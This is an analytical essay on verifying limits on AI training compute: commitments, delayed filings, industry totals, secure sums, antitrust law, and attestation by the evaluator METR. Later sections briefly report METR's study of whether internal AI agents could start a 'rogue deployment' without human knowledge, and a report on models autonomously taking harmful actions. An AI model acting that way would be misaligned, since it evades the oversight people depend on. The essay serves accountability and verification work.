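### Fixing the figure now and revealing it later

A long delay also makes it easier for a dishonest developer to invent a plausible figure. By day 250 it knows outsiders' estimates and the model's benchmark scores, and it can choose a figure to match. A cryptographic commitment forces it to choose the figure earlier. The procedure has five steps.

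1. When training ends, A writes a short record with the run's number, its dates, the counting rules and the total, 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. A generates a long random number and adds it to the record.
3. A runs the whole text through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short code. With the widely used SHA-256, the code is 256 bits long. Changing a single digit of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from a code to the text or to find two texts that share one.
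4. A publishes the code and keeps the text secret.
5. On the agreed date, A publishes the text. Anyone can run it through the same formula and compare the result with the earlier code.

The secrecy depends on the random number in step 2. There are only 180 figures with two significant digits between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Without the random number, rivals who could guess the rest of the record could run all 180 versions through the formula in a fraction of a second and see which one matched.

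Once A has published the code, it can't change the figure without everyone noticing, even if it later disputes an outside estimate or a new chief executive dislikes the number. An auditor who gains access to the records a year later can check them against the figure A originally committed to.

The code does not show that the figure was true when A wrote it down. B could commit to 4 × 10²⁶ after using 10²⁷, and the check in step 5 would succeed. B could also leave the run out, or refuse to reveal the text when the date came. It might also publish several codes for the same run, each hiding a different figure, and later open whichever was most convenient. The agreement can address some of this by requiring exactly one numbered code per developer each quarter, on the same schedule as threshold reports, and by treating a refusal to open it as a breach.

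Developers could make lying harder by committing more often. If B had to publish a code for its running total every day, then to lie it would have to choose each day's false total before it knew which records an inspector might later see. But without an inspector, B could invent 100 daily figures almost as easily as one.

An ordinary hash code also gives rivals no assurance until the developer opens it. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about a hidden number without revealing it. A could use one to show immediately that its committed figure was below 5 × 10²⁶, then publish the exact figure a year later. Both reports would be tied to the same commitment, so A couldn't publish an exact figure that contradicted its first report. But the proof doesn't show that the committed figure is true, so B could just as easily prove that its false figure of 4 × 10²⁶ was below the limit.

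### Anthropic's share filing as a delayed report

Companies that sell shares to the public already publish compute figures late and in summed form, as dollar totals that cover everything the company does with its chips. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document that US law requires for a public share offering. *Anthropic moves toward IPO, stepping up race with OpenAI* (Saini and Wang, 2026) explains that such confidential submissions shield financial details from rivals. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), the public version followed on 26 October and an amended one on 2 November. The October filing covered the first half of the year, so the spending it reported was 118 to 298 days old, much like B's run in the example.

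Reuters reported many details of the draft weeks before the planned disclosure date, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). Anthropic had 22 banks working on the sale and told some of them to assign no more than four bankers, probably because it feared leaks. A pacing scheme that left exact figures with many people for months would also risk leaks.

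The filing's main figure is a compute bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, relays a Wall Street Journal figure of $7.3 billion for all of 2025. If both sources count the same costs, Anthropic spent about $5.0 billion in the second half of 2025, and its compute bill roughly doubled every six months.

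That series is useful to a competitor, but it can't show whether Anthropic kept to a limit on training runs. Tom's Hardware reports that serving customers accounted for $2.38 billion of the half-year total, and that Anthropic gave no breakdown by type of chip and no figure for electrical capacity. The outlet puts spending on training, research and internal use at $5.93 billion or more. That minimum would buy roughly 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the middle of the cost assumptions that gave A's run a price of about $0.9 billion. Anthropic could have used that compute for one run at more than four times A's limit, or for hundreds of small experiments.

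The filing's contracts reveal more about Anthropic's future compute than its accounts do about past training. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The amount due within 12 months is almost four times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the first half of 2026. National Law Review found that Anthropic left the table of these obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the first public version. Anthropic filled it in a week later.

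Single contracts can be even more informative. Tom's Hardware lists an agreement between Anthropic and SpaceXAI for Nvidia chips that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic expects full delivery in December 2026. At $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour, that monthly sum would rent 1.4 to 2.8 million H100-class chips. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in five to ten days. Rivals therefore learn about Anthropic's capacity in advance, even though the document's spending figures are months old.

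An advantage of filings over voluntary compute reports is that investors can sue over a false statement in a registration document, which gave Anthropic a strong legal reason to get the figures right. But filings expose companies one at a time, which a pacing agreement should avoid. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst whom Saini and Wang quote, argued that Anthropic had taken on all the disclosure risk while OpenAI could watch how investors reacted. OpenAI has since postponed its own listing until next year.

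### What the quiet period restricts

When OpenAI published its perplexity figures in November, one explanation for Anthropic's silence was that securities law prevented it from publishing comparable figures. *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, a post on the personal finance blog Financial Samurai, makes a strong version of this claim, describing Anthropic as "legally prevented from telling you anything" during its share sale.

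The law is narrower than that. SEC's *quiet period*, an explanation by the US securities regulator, notes that federal law doesn't define the term. During this period, a company must take care that its communications about the offering follow the rules. The period lasts at least from when the company files its registration statement until the regulator's staff declare the statement effective. The concern is "gun-jumping", or offering shares in ways the rules don't allow.

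However, "offer" can be a broad term. The law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *Communications during the IPO Process Best Practices and Pitfalls* (2025) warns that the regulator may object even to statements about a company's growth. Consequences can include a delay to the sale and a right for buyers to return their shares. A surprise announcement that Anthropic had trained its best model with half the compute its rivals used could easily look like promotion.

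FindLaw's *Exemption from sections 2(a)(10) and 5(c) of the Act for certain communications* covers factual business information that a company regularly releases. The information must be meant for people such as customers and suppliers rather than for investors, and must come from employees or agents who have historically provided it. A FLOP figure would fit this exemption badly because Anthropic has never published one. Talking about its products was evidently less of a problem, since in September, three months after submitting the draft, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

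The quiet period is a fair reason for Anthropic to hesitate for a while before publishing a new kind of figure, but it doesn't ban disclosing compute. Anthropic could have put the number in the S-1 itself, and giving it confidentially to an auditor would hardly count as selling shares. The regulator's minimum period was also over by the time trading began on 19 November, although companies commonly stay cautious for another 25 days, in this case until 14 December. And the period can't explain why Anthropic met none of the nine compute indicators in the 2025 transparency index, months before it submitted the draft. A developer that was already publishing compute reports on a fixed schedule before it filed would have a better claim to the exemption.

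### Large bond trades

The US corporate bond market has combined coarse and delayed disclosure for two decades. Since July 2002, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers, has run TRACE, a system that publishes bond trades soon after dealers report them. Dealers worried about large trades because a dealer that buys a big block of bonds usually has to resell it, and buyers who know how much it holds can hold out for a lower price.

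FINRA publishes bond trade prices promptly but caps the size it shows. A trade above $5 million in an investment-grade bond appears only as "more than $5 million", and the cap for riskier, high-yield bonds is $1 million. FINRA releases the exact size later, originally after 18 months and more recently after six. By then the dealer has normally sold the bonds. A pacing agreement could work the same way, with a prompt report that training compute has passed a threshold and the exact figure a year later.

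Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006), in *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, studied trades by insurance companies and estimated that trading costs fell by about half for bonds whose prices TRACE made public. Costs also fell by about 20% for bonds TRACE didn't cover, so either the benefits spread to those bonds or something else was also lowering costs.

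Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2007) ran a cleaner test in *Transparency and Liquidity*, comparing medium-grade bonds whose trades became public with similar bonds whose trades did not. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for the newly public bonds, except on very large trades, and trading volume did not increase. The evidence for dealers' fears was stronger in the high-yield market. In *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*, Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2013) examined each phase of the system's expansion. In the last phase, which covered mainly high-yield bonds, the daily variation in prices fell by 24.7% and trading activity fell by 41.3%. Disclosure can therefore make a market fairer for customers but reduce trading, even when the published sizes of large trades are capped.

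These studies measure the effect of publishing trades at all, so they provide little evidence about the caps or the delay. In 2019 FINRA proposed a pilot to test these directly by raising the caps for some bonds and withholding all information about trades above the new caps for 48 hours, but it never ran the pilot. Bond reporting is also an easier case than AI disclosure in two ways. Dealers report to a regulator that can inspect their books and fine them, and a bond position stops being sensitive once the dealer has sold it, whereas a training method may stay valuable for as long as its developer uses it.

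## Publishing only industry totals

A delay protects a developer's figure only until the publication date. An industry total keeps the figure private permanently, because each developer gives its number to a collector who publishes only the sum. However, the total describes the group, while a limit on training runs is usually a promise each developer makes separately.

### What a total can show

Suppose the pacing agreement has five members, each of which trains one large model during the year and has promised to stay within 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rest of this section gives compute in units of 10²⁶ FLOP unless it states otherwise. Developer B breaks the limit again, this time using 9. C uses exactly 5, A its usual 3.4, D 1.6 and E 1.0. The members have also agreed on a collective ceiling of 25, five times the individual limit. Their total is 20, which is under the ceiling even though B used nearly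 twice its individual limit.

A total works well for questions about the group. If the same five developers used 8 the year before, a total of 20 means their compute grew 2.5-fold, compared with the fivefold annual growth of the largest runs in recent years. That would be good evidence of a slowdown, and publishing each developer's figure wouldn't strengthen it. A truthful total of 20 also proves that the group stayed within its collective ceiling.

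The total is much weaker evidence about individual limits. A total above 25 would prove that somebody broke the limit, and a total of 5 or less would prove that nobody did. Anything in between could occur whether or not somebody broke it. B can hide its excess of 4 here because A, D and E left 9 units of their allowances unused. If all three used their full allowance the next year, the total would reach 29 and everyone would see that the group had broken its ceiling, but B could claim to have used 5 like the rest. The others could only respond collectively, for example by all resuming larger runs.

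### Subtracting one's own figure

Members know more than the public does, because each can take its own figure off the total.

| Developer | Own figure | Sum of the other four | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9 | 11 | 2.75 |
| C | 5 | 15 | 3.75 |
| A | 3.4 | 16.6 | 4.15 |
| D | 1.6 | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| E | 1.0 | 19 | 4.75 |

Every average is below 5, so an honest member can't tell from subtraction alone that someone cheated. B benefits most, because it learns that its rivals used, on average, less than a third as much compute as it did, and so that breaking the limit has put it well ahead.

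Outside estimates can change this. If E is confident from public evidence that D used less than 4, then A, B and C together used more than 15, and at least one of them must have broken the limit, but E can't tell which. A comes under suspicion even though it kept its promise, and it may feel pressure to publish the exact figure it wanted to keep private.

Members can also pool what they know. If four of them compare figures, they have the fifth member's figure exactly.

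Changes in membership can also reveal individual figures. Suppose D leaves, and the collector restates this year's total without D so that next year's growth rate covers the same developers. Anyone can subtract the restated total of 18.4 from the original 20 to get D's 1.6. Without a restatement, a membership change reveals less, but rivals can still estimate a developer's figure. If a sixth developer joins and the next total is 27, a rival who expects the original five to have grown by at most 20% can place the newcomer between 3 and 7. The collector should therefore never publish totals for the same period with and without one member, and should try to admit new members at least two at a time, although both rules make growth harder to track.

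### When a total is unsafe to publish

Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish sales or output for an industry with few firms, and they have developed standard tests for it.

The simplest is a *minimum number of contributors*. With two, each finds the other's figure by subtraction, so offices commonly require at least three. A *dominance rule* blocks a total if the largest one or two contributors make up more than a set share of it. The *p-percent rule* tests how closely one contributor could estimate another's figure. A total fails if:

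total − largest figure − second-largest figure < (p ÷ 100) × largest figure

The reasoning is that the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest contributor's figure most accurately. When it subtracts its own figure from the total, the remainder is the largest figure plus all the smaller ones, so its estimate is off by the sum of the smaller ones. If that error is less than p percent of the largest figure, the estimate is too accurate.

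In the five-developer case, C subtracts its own 5 from the total and learns that B used at most 15. B actually used 9, so C's estimate is 67% too high, and the total passes at any p an office would be likely to choose. Suppose instead that only B, C and a small developer, F, take part, and that F used 0.5. The total is 14.5, which is again under the collective ceiling (15 for three members), but C's subtraction now gives 9.5, only 5.6% above B's true figure.

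| Test (with illustrative cut-offs) | 9, 5, 3.4, 1.6 and 1.0 | 9, 5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | passes | passes |
| Largest contributor at most 75% of the total | passes (45%) | passes (62%) |
| Two largest at most 85% | passes (70%) | fails (97%) |
| p-percent rule with p = 10 | passes (67%) | fails (5.6%) |

A count of contributors is a poor safeguard on its own, since a third member that uses hardly any compute hides almost nothing.

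The p-percent rule in this form assumes that C knows nothing about the smaller developers beforehand, which is too optimistic for AI. If C could estimate the combined total for A, D and E, which is 6, to within 50%, it would put that total between 3 and 9, and B between 6 and 12. Every value in B's range is over the limit, so C would know that B had cheated. Statistical offices have a stricter version of the rule that allows for such prior knowledge.

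A statistical office would call that a failure of confidentiality, but the honest members of a pacing agreement would welcome it. The better a total protects each member's figure, the less it helps the others find a member that broke the limit.

### Adding noise

The collector could add a random amount to the total before publishing it. This works for large groups, because the noise needed to hide one contributor is small compared with the sum, but with five developers that noise would be large compared with the sum.

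Differential privacy, the most rigorous version of the idea, scales the noise to the largest change one contributor could make to the total. If a developer could contribute anything up to 10, and the collector chooses a privacy setting of 1 (smaller values mean more noise), the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14, or 71% of the total of 20. If 1,000 developers had used 4 each, the same noise would be about 0.35% of their total.

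Smaller amounts of noise hide little and still make the total unreliable. If the collector changed the three-developer total by up to 10% either way, C's estimate for B would fall between about 8 and 11 instead of at 9.5, which still reveals roughly how much B used. With the same noise, a published total of 24 in the five-developer case could mean a true total anywhere from 21.8 to 26.7, so nobody could tell whether the group had stayed within its ceiling of 25.

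### Adding up figures that nobody sees

A collector who holds all developers' exact figures must protect them from hackers and rivals for years. Secure multi-party computation makes the collector unnecessary. These methods let several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs, and sums are the easiest results to calculate this way.

In the three-developer group, the figures in units of 10²⁵ FLOP are 90 for B, 50 for C and 5 for F.

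1. Each developer splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to it once everyone ignores the thousands. B might split 90 into 412, 305 and 373, which add up to 1,090.
2. Each developer keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each adds up the pieces it now holds, drops the thousands and publishes the result.
4. Anyone can add the three published results and drop the thousands to get the total.

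| | Held by B | Held by C | Held by F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of B's 90 | 412 | 305 | 373 |
| Pieces of C's 50 | 871 | 26 | 153 |
| Pieces of F's 5 | 240 | 698 | 67 |
| Published result | 523 | 29 | 593 |

The published results add up to 1,145, so the total is 145, or 14.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. C has seen only 305, which is one piece of B's figure, and B was equally likely to send 305 whatever its figure was.

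C can still subtract its own 50 from 145. The method hides the inputs but doesn't limit what members can infer from the total, so they still need the p-percent rule or something like it. That test is awkward to run when nobody can see the individual figures, but the members could build it into the computation and release the total only if it passes.

Employers in Greater Boston have used secure computation to measure pay gaps between men and women. Computer scientists at Boston University built the system for the Boston Women's Workforce Council. Companies enter payroll data they would be reluctant to show one another, and the council receives only the combined figures. So ordinary companies can use the method and will trust it with sensitive data. But because dozens of employers took part, their totals were much safer to publish than a total for five AI developers would be.

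The computation also accepts any figure a developer enters. If B enters 40 instead of 90, the total comes out at a plausible 95. A proof that every entry lies between 0 and 50 would block B's true figure of 90 but allow the false 40. The last developer to publish its result in step 3 could also work out the total first, then choose a result that changes the total to whatever it wants. The parties can prevent this by having everyone publish a cryptographic commitment to their result before anyone reveals one. Commitments to the inputs would let an inspector check them later, but until then nobody else has B's figure, so nobody can ask B to justify it.

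Anonymity may also make some developers more honest, because a developer that would lie in a report under its own name has less reason to lie about its contribution to a total, particularly if the group is well below its ceiling. In the five-developer case, B could truthfully report its 9 and the total would still be under the ceiling. This is a guess about incentives, and it would no longer hold once B's rivals had outside estimates good enough to identify B.

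### Competition law

Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, even in the form of a total. In the EU, Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union can apply to an exchange of information that is likely to influence competitors' strategies. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors list costs, capacity, production and quantities as potentially sensitive. Rivals can infer something about costs and capacity from training compute, so the same caution probably applies to it.

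The Commission considers aggregated figures much less of a problem than individual ones, unless they come from a few companies with a large share of the market. Five frontier developers fit that exception fairly well. In the guidelines' example about prices, learning that "someone" has undercut the rest may be enough for colluding companies in a very tight and stable group to retaliate, even if they don't know who it was. E drew the same kind of conclusion about A, B and C.

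The Commission also regards older information as safer, because it is less useful for catching a deviation in time to threaten prompt retaliation. In past cases it treated company figures more than a year old as historical, although it says each case needs its own assessment. If B published its figure 250 days after training began, as in the example of delayed reporting, the figure would still be recent by that standard. Competition authorities therefore object to prompt, informative data for much the same reason that a pacing agreement needs it, which is that it helps participants catch deviations quickly.

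Having a neutral party collect the data reduces the antitrust risk but does not remove it. Simmons & Simmons' *What’s in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* notes that members of a data pool should in principle see only their own information and the final aggregate. The law firm Mills & Reeve lists an independent trustee among the ways to reduce the risk, along with "clean teams", separate staff who handle the data. Even so, Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the UK competition authority opened an investigation in February into suspected information-sharing among hotel chains through a shared data provider. According to the firm, liability in two recent US appeals over pricing algorithms depended on whether the tool pooled competitors' non-public information. A secure sum also pools such information, even though nobody sees the inputs, but it produces a compute total,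 which is very different from a recommended room price.

Publishing the total to everyone doesn't remove the problem either. The Commission warns that competitors can communicate through public announcements, and that even incorrect information may influence what they do.

#### The US safe harbour and its withdrawal

US antitrust agencies used to have a numerical test for exchanges of price or cost data. A 1996 policy statement on health care, which other industries also relied on, described a "safety zone" of exchanges the agencies would not normally challenge. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published statistic needed at least five contributors, none accounting for more than 25% of it. The five-developer total would have failed because B makes up 45% of it. With B at 9, the total would have had to be at least 36 to pass.

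The agencies withdrew this statement in 2023. They have also withdrawn their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, according to DLA Piper (2026). One antitrust expert told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that many had relied on the 1996 statement for nearly three decades, and asked the agencies to revive and update it.

According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission opened a joint inquiry on 23 February into possible new guidance. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, asks them in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) to restore the old safety zone as a baseline and extend it to data that are aggregated, anonymised or sufficiently old. Industry totals would be obvious candidates for such a rule, but a minimum of five contributors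 and a 25% cap on each one's share would still exclude many of them.

#### What changed for AI in 2026

When Amodei called for a slower pace of development in September, he also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said he was giving a personal opinion, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

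The Department of Justice was more open to guidance. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said the government was considering an update to its policy on sharing cybersecurity information and that no AI company had yet asked him for a meeting (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

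An updated cybersecurity policy might not help much with compute. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the existing 2014 policy covers technical information such as signs of an attack, not output, costs or strategic plans. A compute total is closer to those business details than to technical information. The article also warns that guidance from the agencies wouldn't stop private plaintiffs. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI, and their complaint draws on the companies' public statements.

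In mid-November, the debate was still over whether to issue guidance. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance or a "business review letter", in which the Department of Justice gives its view of a specific plan. One argued that agencies shouldn't weigh safety benefits against lost competition, and that a Supreme Court precedent arguably forbids it. If that expert is right, developers could more easily defend an industry total as a safety statistic they publish independently of any pact than as a way to enforce one.

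### Four companies and one public report

The evaluator METR has already collected confidential information from four competing developers and published a single report on them, though it covered safety and gave no compute total. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust.

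Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and described how it used and monitored AI and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that included only the non-public information the companies had approved for disclosure. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR also tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies, which partly served the same purpose as publishing only a total.

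The process shows that direct competitors will give sensitive information to one trusted body and let it publish a conclusion about the group. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this access let METR bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

The terms were generous to the companies. Any company could leave silently any time before approving its information for the report. METR did not routinely say where companies had removed or anonymised details, and flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good working relationships influenced these choices, and that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It wants clearer standards for future assessments.

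A compute total would be unreliable under the same terms. If B left silently before the collector added up the figures, the total would fall from 20 to 11, and the remaining four would appear far below their joint limit of 20. Readers would not know that the one developer over the limit was missing. Redaction is also a bigger problem for a sum, because a total that omits one member's figure is wrong, while an analyst can often support a written conclusion without one detail. The collector would have to name the members before asking for any figures and announce every withdrawal. Some companies might then refuse to join, but their refusal would at least be public.

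## Having an outside party check the exact figure

False reports are harder to detect when developers disclose less about their compute. Suppose the limit is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Developer B trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP but reports "below". Outside estimates are too rough to contradict it. If B reports a wide range instead, the range will be consistent with almost any account of its chips and electricity. Nobody can check a delayed figure until B publishes it, and an industry total, even one calculated as a secure sum, includes whatever number B enters.

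B can show an outside party its exact figure and the records behind it, and that party then tells everyone else only whether B was above or below the limit. This statement is called an attestation. Rivals learn no more about B's compute than they would from a threshold report, but they have more reason to believe the attestation.

How much better depends on the checker. In the running example, outsiders start out 73% confident that Developer A kept the limit. If every developer over the limit would falsely report "below" unless the checker caught it, then after an attested "below":

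confidence = 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.27 × chance that the checker misses a false report)

| Chance that the checker catches a false "below" | Confidence that A kept the limit |
|---|---|
| 0% (no checker) | 73% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 99% | 99.6% |

In every row, the leak is at most 0.45 bits, the amount an honest threshold report leaks. The parties can therefore raise assurance by giving the checker better access, without publishing anything more precise.

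### Who gets which details

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "differential disclosure". It sorts what a developer knows into information about development, risks and safeguards. Details of development, including the compute for current and upcoming training runs, would go only to governments. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information themselves. A report on a safety incident, for example, would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, compute and data. A developer could also tell some government offices more than others.

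Giving the exact figure only to an outside office protects trade secrets well, but rivals would learn nothing about compute from that alone. A pacing agreement would also have to require the office to tell the other parties whether the developer kept its promise. The EU's AI Office can already request training compute to two significant figures, so a government body could do this job, but the AI Act doesn't require it to confirm anything to competitors.

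Kolt and colleagues want a government recipient to be independent and to have the security to protect what it receives, the technical skill to understand it, and the authority and resources to act on it. They admit that governments will need time and talent to develop these qualities. They also expect some developers to misreport, by accident or on purpose, and suggest legal penalties and independent auditors to discourage it.

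Their voluntary version relies on something like a bond, which developers would pay before joining and get back gradually as they took part in good faith. B's breach suggests roughly how large a pacing bond would need to be. If B were exposed 30 days after training ended, it would gain only $300 million, so with a 90% chance of exposure the bond would have to exceed about $330 million. Without a checker, B would keep the gain for longer and be less likely to lose the bond, so the bond would have to be billions of dollars.

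### The effective-compute estimate METR saw in 2025

No developer appears to have had an outside party attest that a training run stayed within a compute limit. The nearest precedents are reviews of Anthropic by METR, the nonprofit evaluator that also produced the four-company report.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models autonomously taking harmful actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic removed some passages before publication and asked METR to comment publicly on the removals.

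METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what Anthropic gave METR. METR read the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of an internal critique. It also saw sample data from earlier tests, as well as the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. Anthropic answered further questions in writing and in interviews, and filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR expected to rely on in its assessment.

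METR asked Anthropic how it had calculated the growth in effective compute from one model to the next. The answer mattered because part of the safety case was that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks. If effective compute had increased hugely from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, tests might have missed a large jump in ability. Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase but kept it out of the public report.

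METR judged the redactions by four tests:

- how much Anthropic removed, and of what kind
- whether its public reasons for removing it held up
- whether the result struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report

METR found that the redactions were fairly small, that Anthropic had marked every one, and that publishing the missing details would plausibly have helped competitors. It judged that the only redactions that mattered to its assessment were the effective-compute estimate and some details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1, and it thought Anthropic was right to make them. At METR's suggestion, the final public version mentions that Anthropic had shared this information.

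A reader of the two documents therefore knows that the estimate exists, that it mattered, and that an outsider saw it and asked how Anthropic had calculated it, which is much more than a blank space would have told them. But METR vouched for a conclusion about risk and did not give a bound on compute, such as an increase of less than tenfold, which a pacing agreement would need. METR also worked from Anthropic's own estimate and explanations, and it does not describe recalculating the figure from training records. This kind of check seems adequate for a cooperative developer with a fairly weak model, but it would be poor protection against a developer trying to hide a breach.

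METR (2026) applied the same four tests in March, when Anthropic again shared an unredacted report, about Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report less favourably. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal staff survey, but contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because METR thought the survey's sample size and wording made it weak evidence.

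The May review shows that a checker with privileged access can still publish an unwelcome verdict. It also exposes a gap in the rules on redaction. Readers can see when a developer has blacked out a number, and a reviewer can comment on it, but there is no redaction to see or judge if the developer never put the number in the document. A compute checker should therefore report on all the evidence the developer withheld, including evidence that never appeared in a draft.

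### What METR could publish about Anthropic's acceleration

METR's next investigation produced a public statement about training compute itself. METR staff worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research.

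thezvi quotes METR's account of its access at length. Anthropic provided training compute metrics in many areas, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, and benchmark scores for models it had not released. METR also saw data on how fully Anthropic used its chips, its internal analyses and surveys, and records of spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive. Two of its researchers met METR often and spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data. Their help probably made the work possible in 11 weeks, but it also meant that much of the evidence came through the company under review. METR itself described its "pipeline of information" as relatively narrow, The Indian Express reports.

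METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had grown at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Infobae reports that METR put this share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

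ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

This coarse statement about a private figure comes close to an attestation because it came from a party that had seen the underlying data. It is limited evidence about pacing, since Anthropic's training compute could have kept growing fivefold a year, or faster, without contradicting METR. METR ruled out only that a change in this growth rate explained the faster progress. No one can work out from the statement how large any run was or whether it would have broken a given limit.

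Rivals can also learn something about efficiency from the statement, even though it contains no compute figure. Suppose Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, its efficiency grew threefold a year before October 2025, and AECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Effective compute then grew 15-fold a year in the earlier period. If AECI later rose 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have grown 15^1.9, or about 170-fold, a year, and efficiency would have had to grow 34-fold. The ends of METR's confidence interval put efficiency growth at 12-fold and 390-fold. These rough numbers depend on convenient assumptions, and I wouldn't expect a competitor to learn much from the exact values. But with faster growth in compute ruled out, rivals know that Anthropic's methods, or its use of AI to develop them, improved much faster than before.

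METR listed several reasons to doubt its own estimate of the acceleration. AECI may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed progress up further. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

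### When the evidence is missing

Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could describe its level of access, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and its findings did depend on material Anthropic removed, which included most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

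Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities), defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up gives away commercially sensitive information and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He said Anthropic was still weighing this trade-off and promised a report with its own analysis in the coming weeks.

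McCandlish's argument is a good reason to hide research methods. If METR had found that one training technique explained most of the gains, publishing that finding could well have accelerated Anthropic's competitors. The argument is a weaker reason to hide conclusions, and Anthropic did let METR publish the conclusion about compute. A short statement about training compute got through a very aggressive round of redaction, which is encouraging for coarse disclosure. But readers have only the word "confident" to go on, and can't see whether METR found that compute growth was flat, slightly lower or much lower.

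The investigation also produced an unredacted report that someone with more authority could read. thezvi suggests that Congress should request it, by subpoena if necessary. A pacing agreement could arrange this in advance by requiring the checker to keep its unredacted report and show it to an agreed arbitrator if another party disputes the result.

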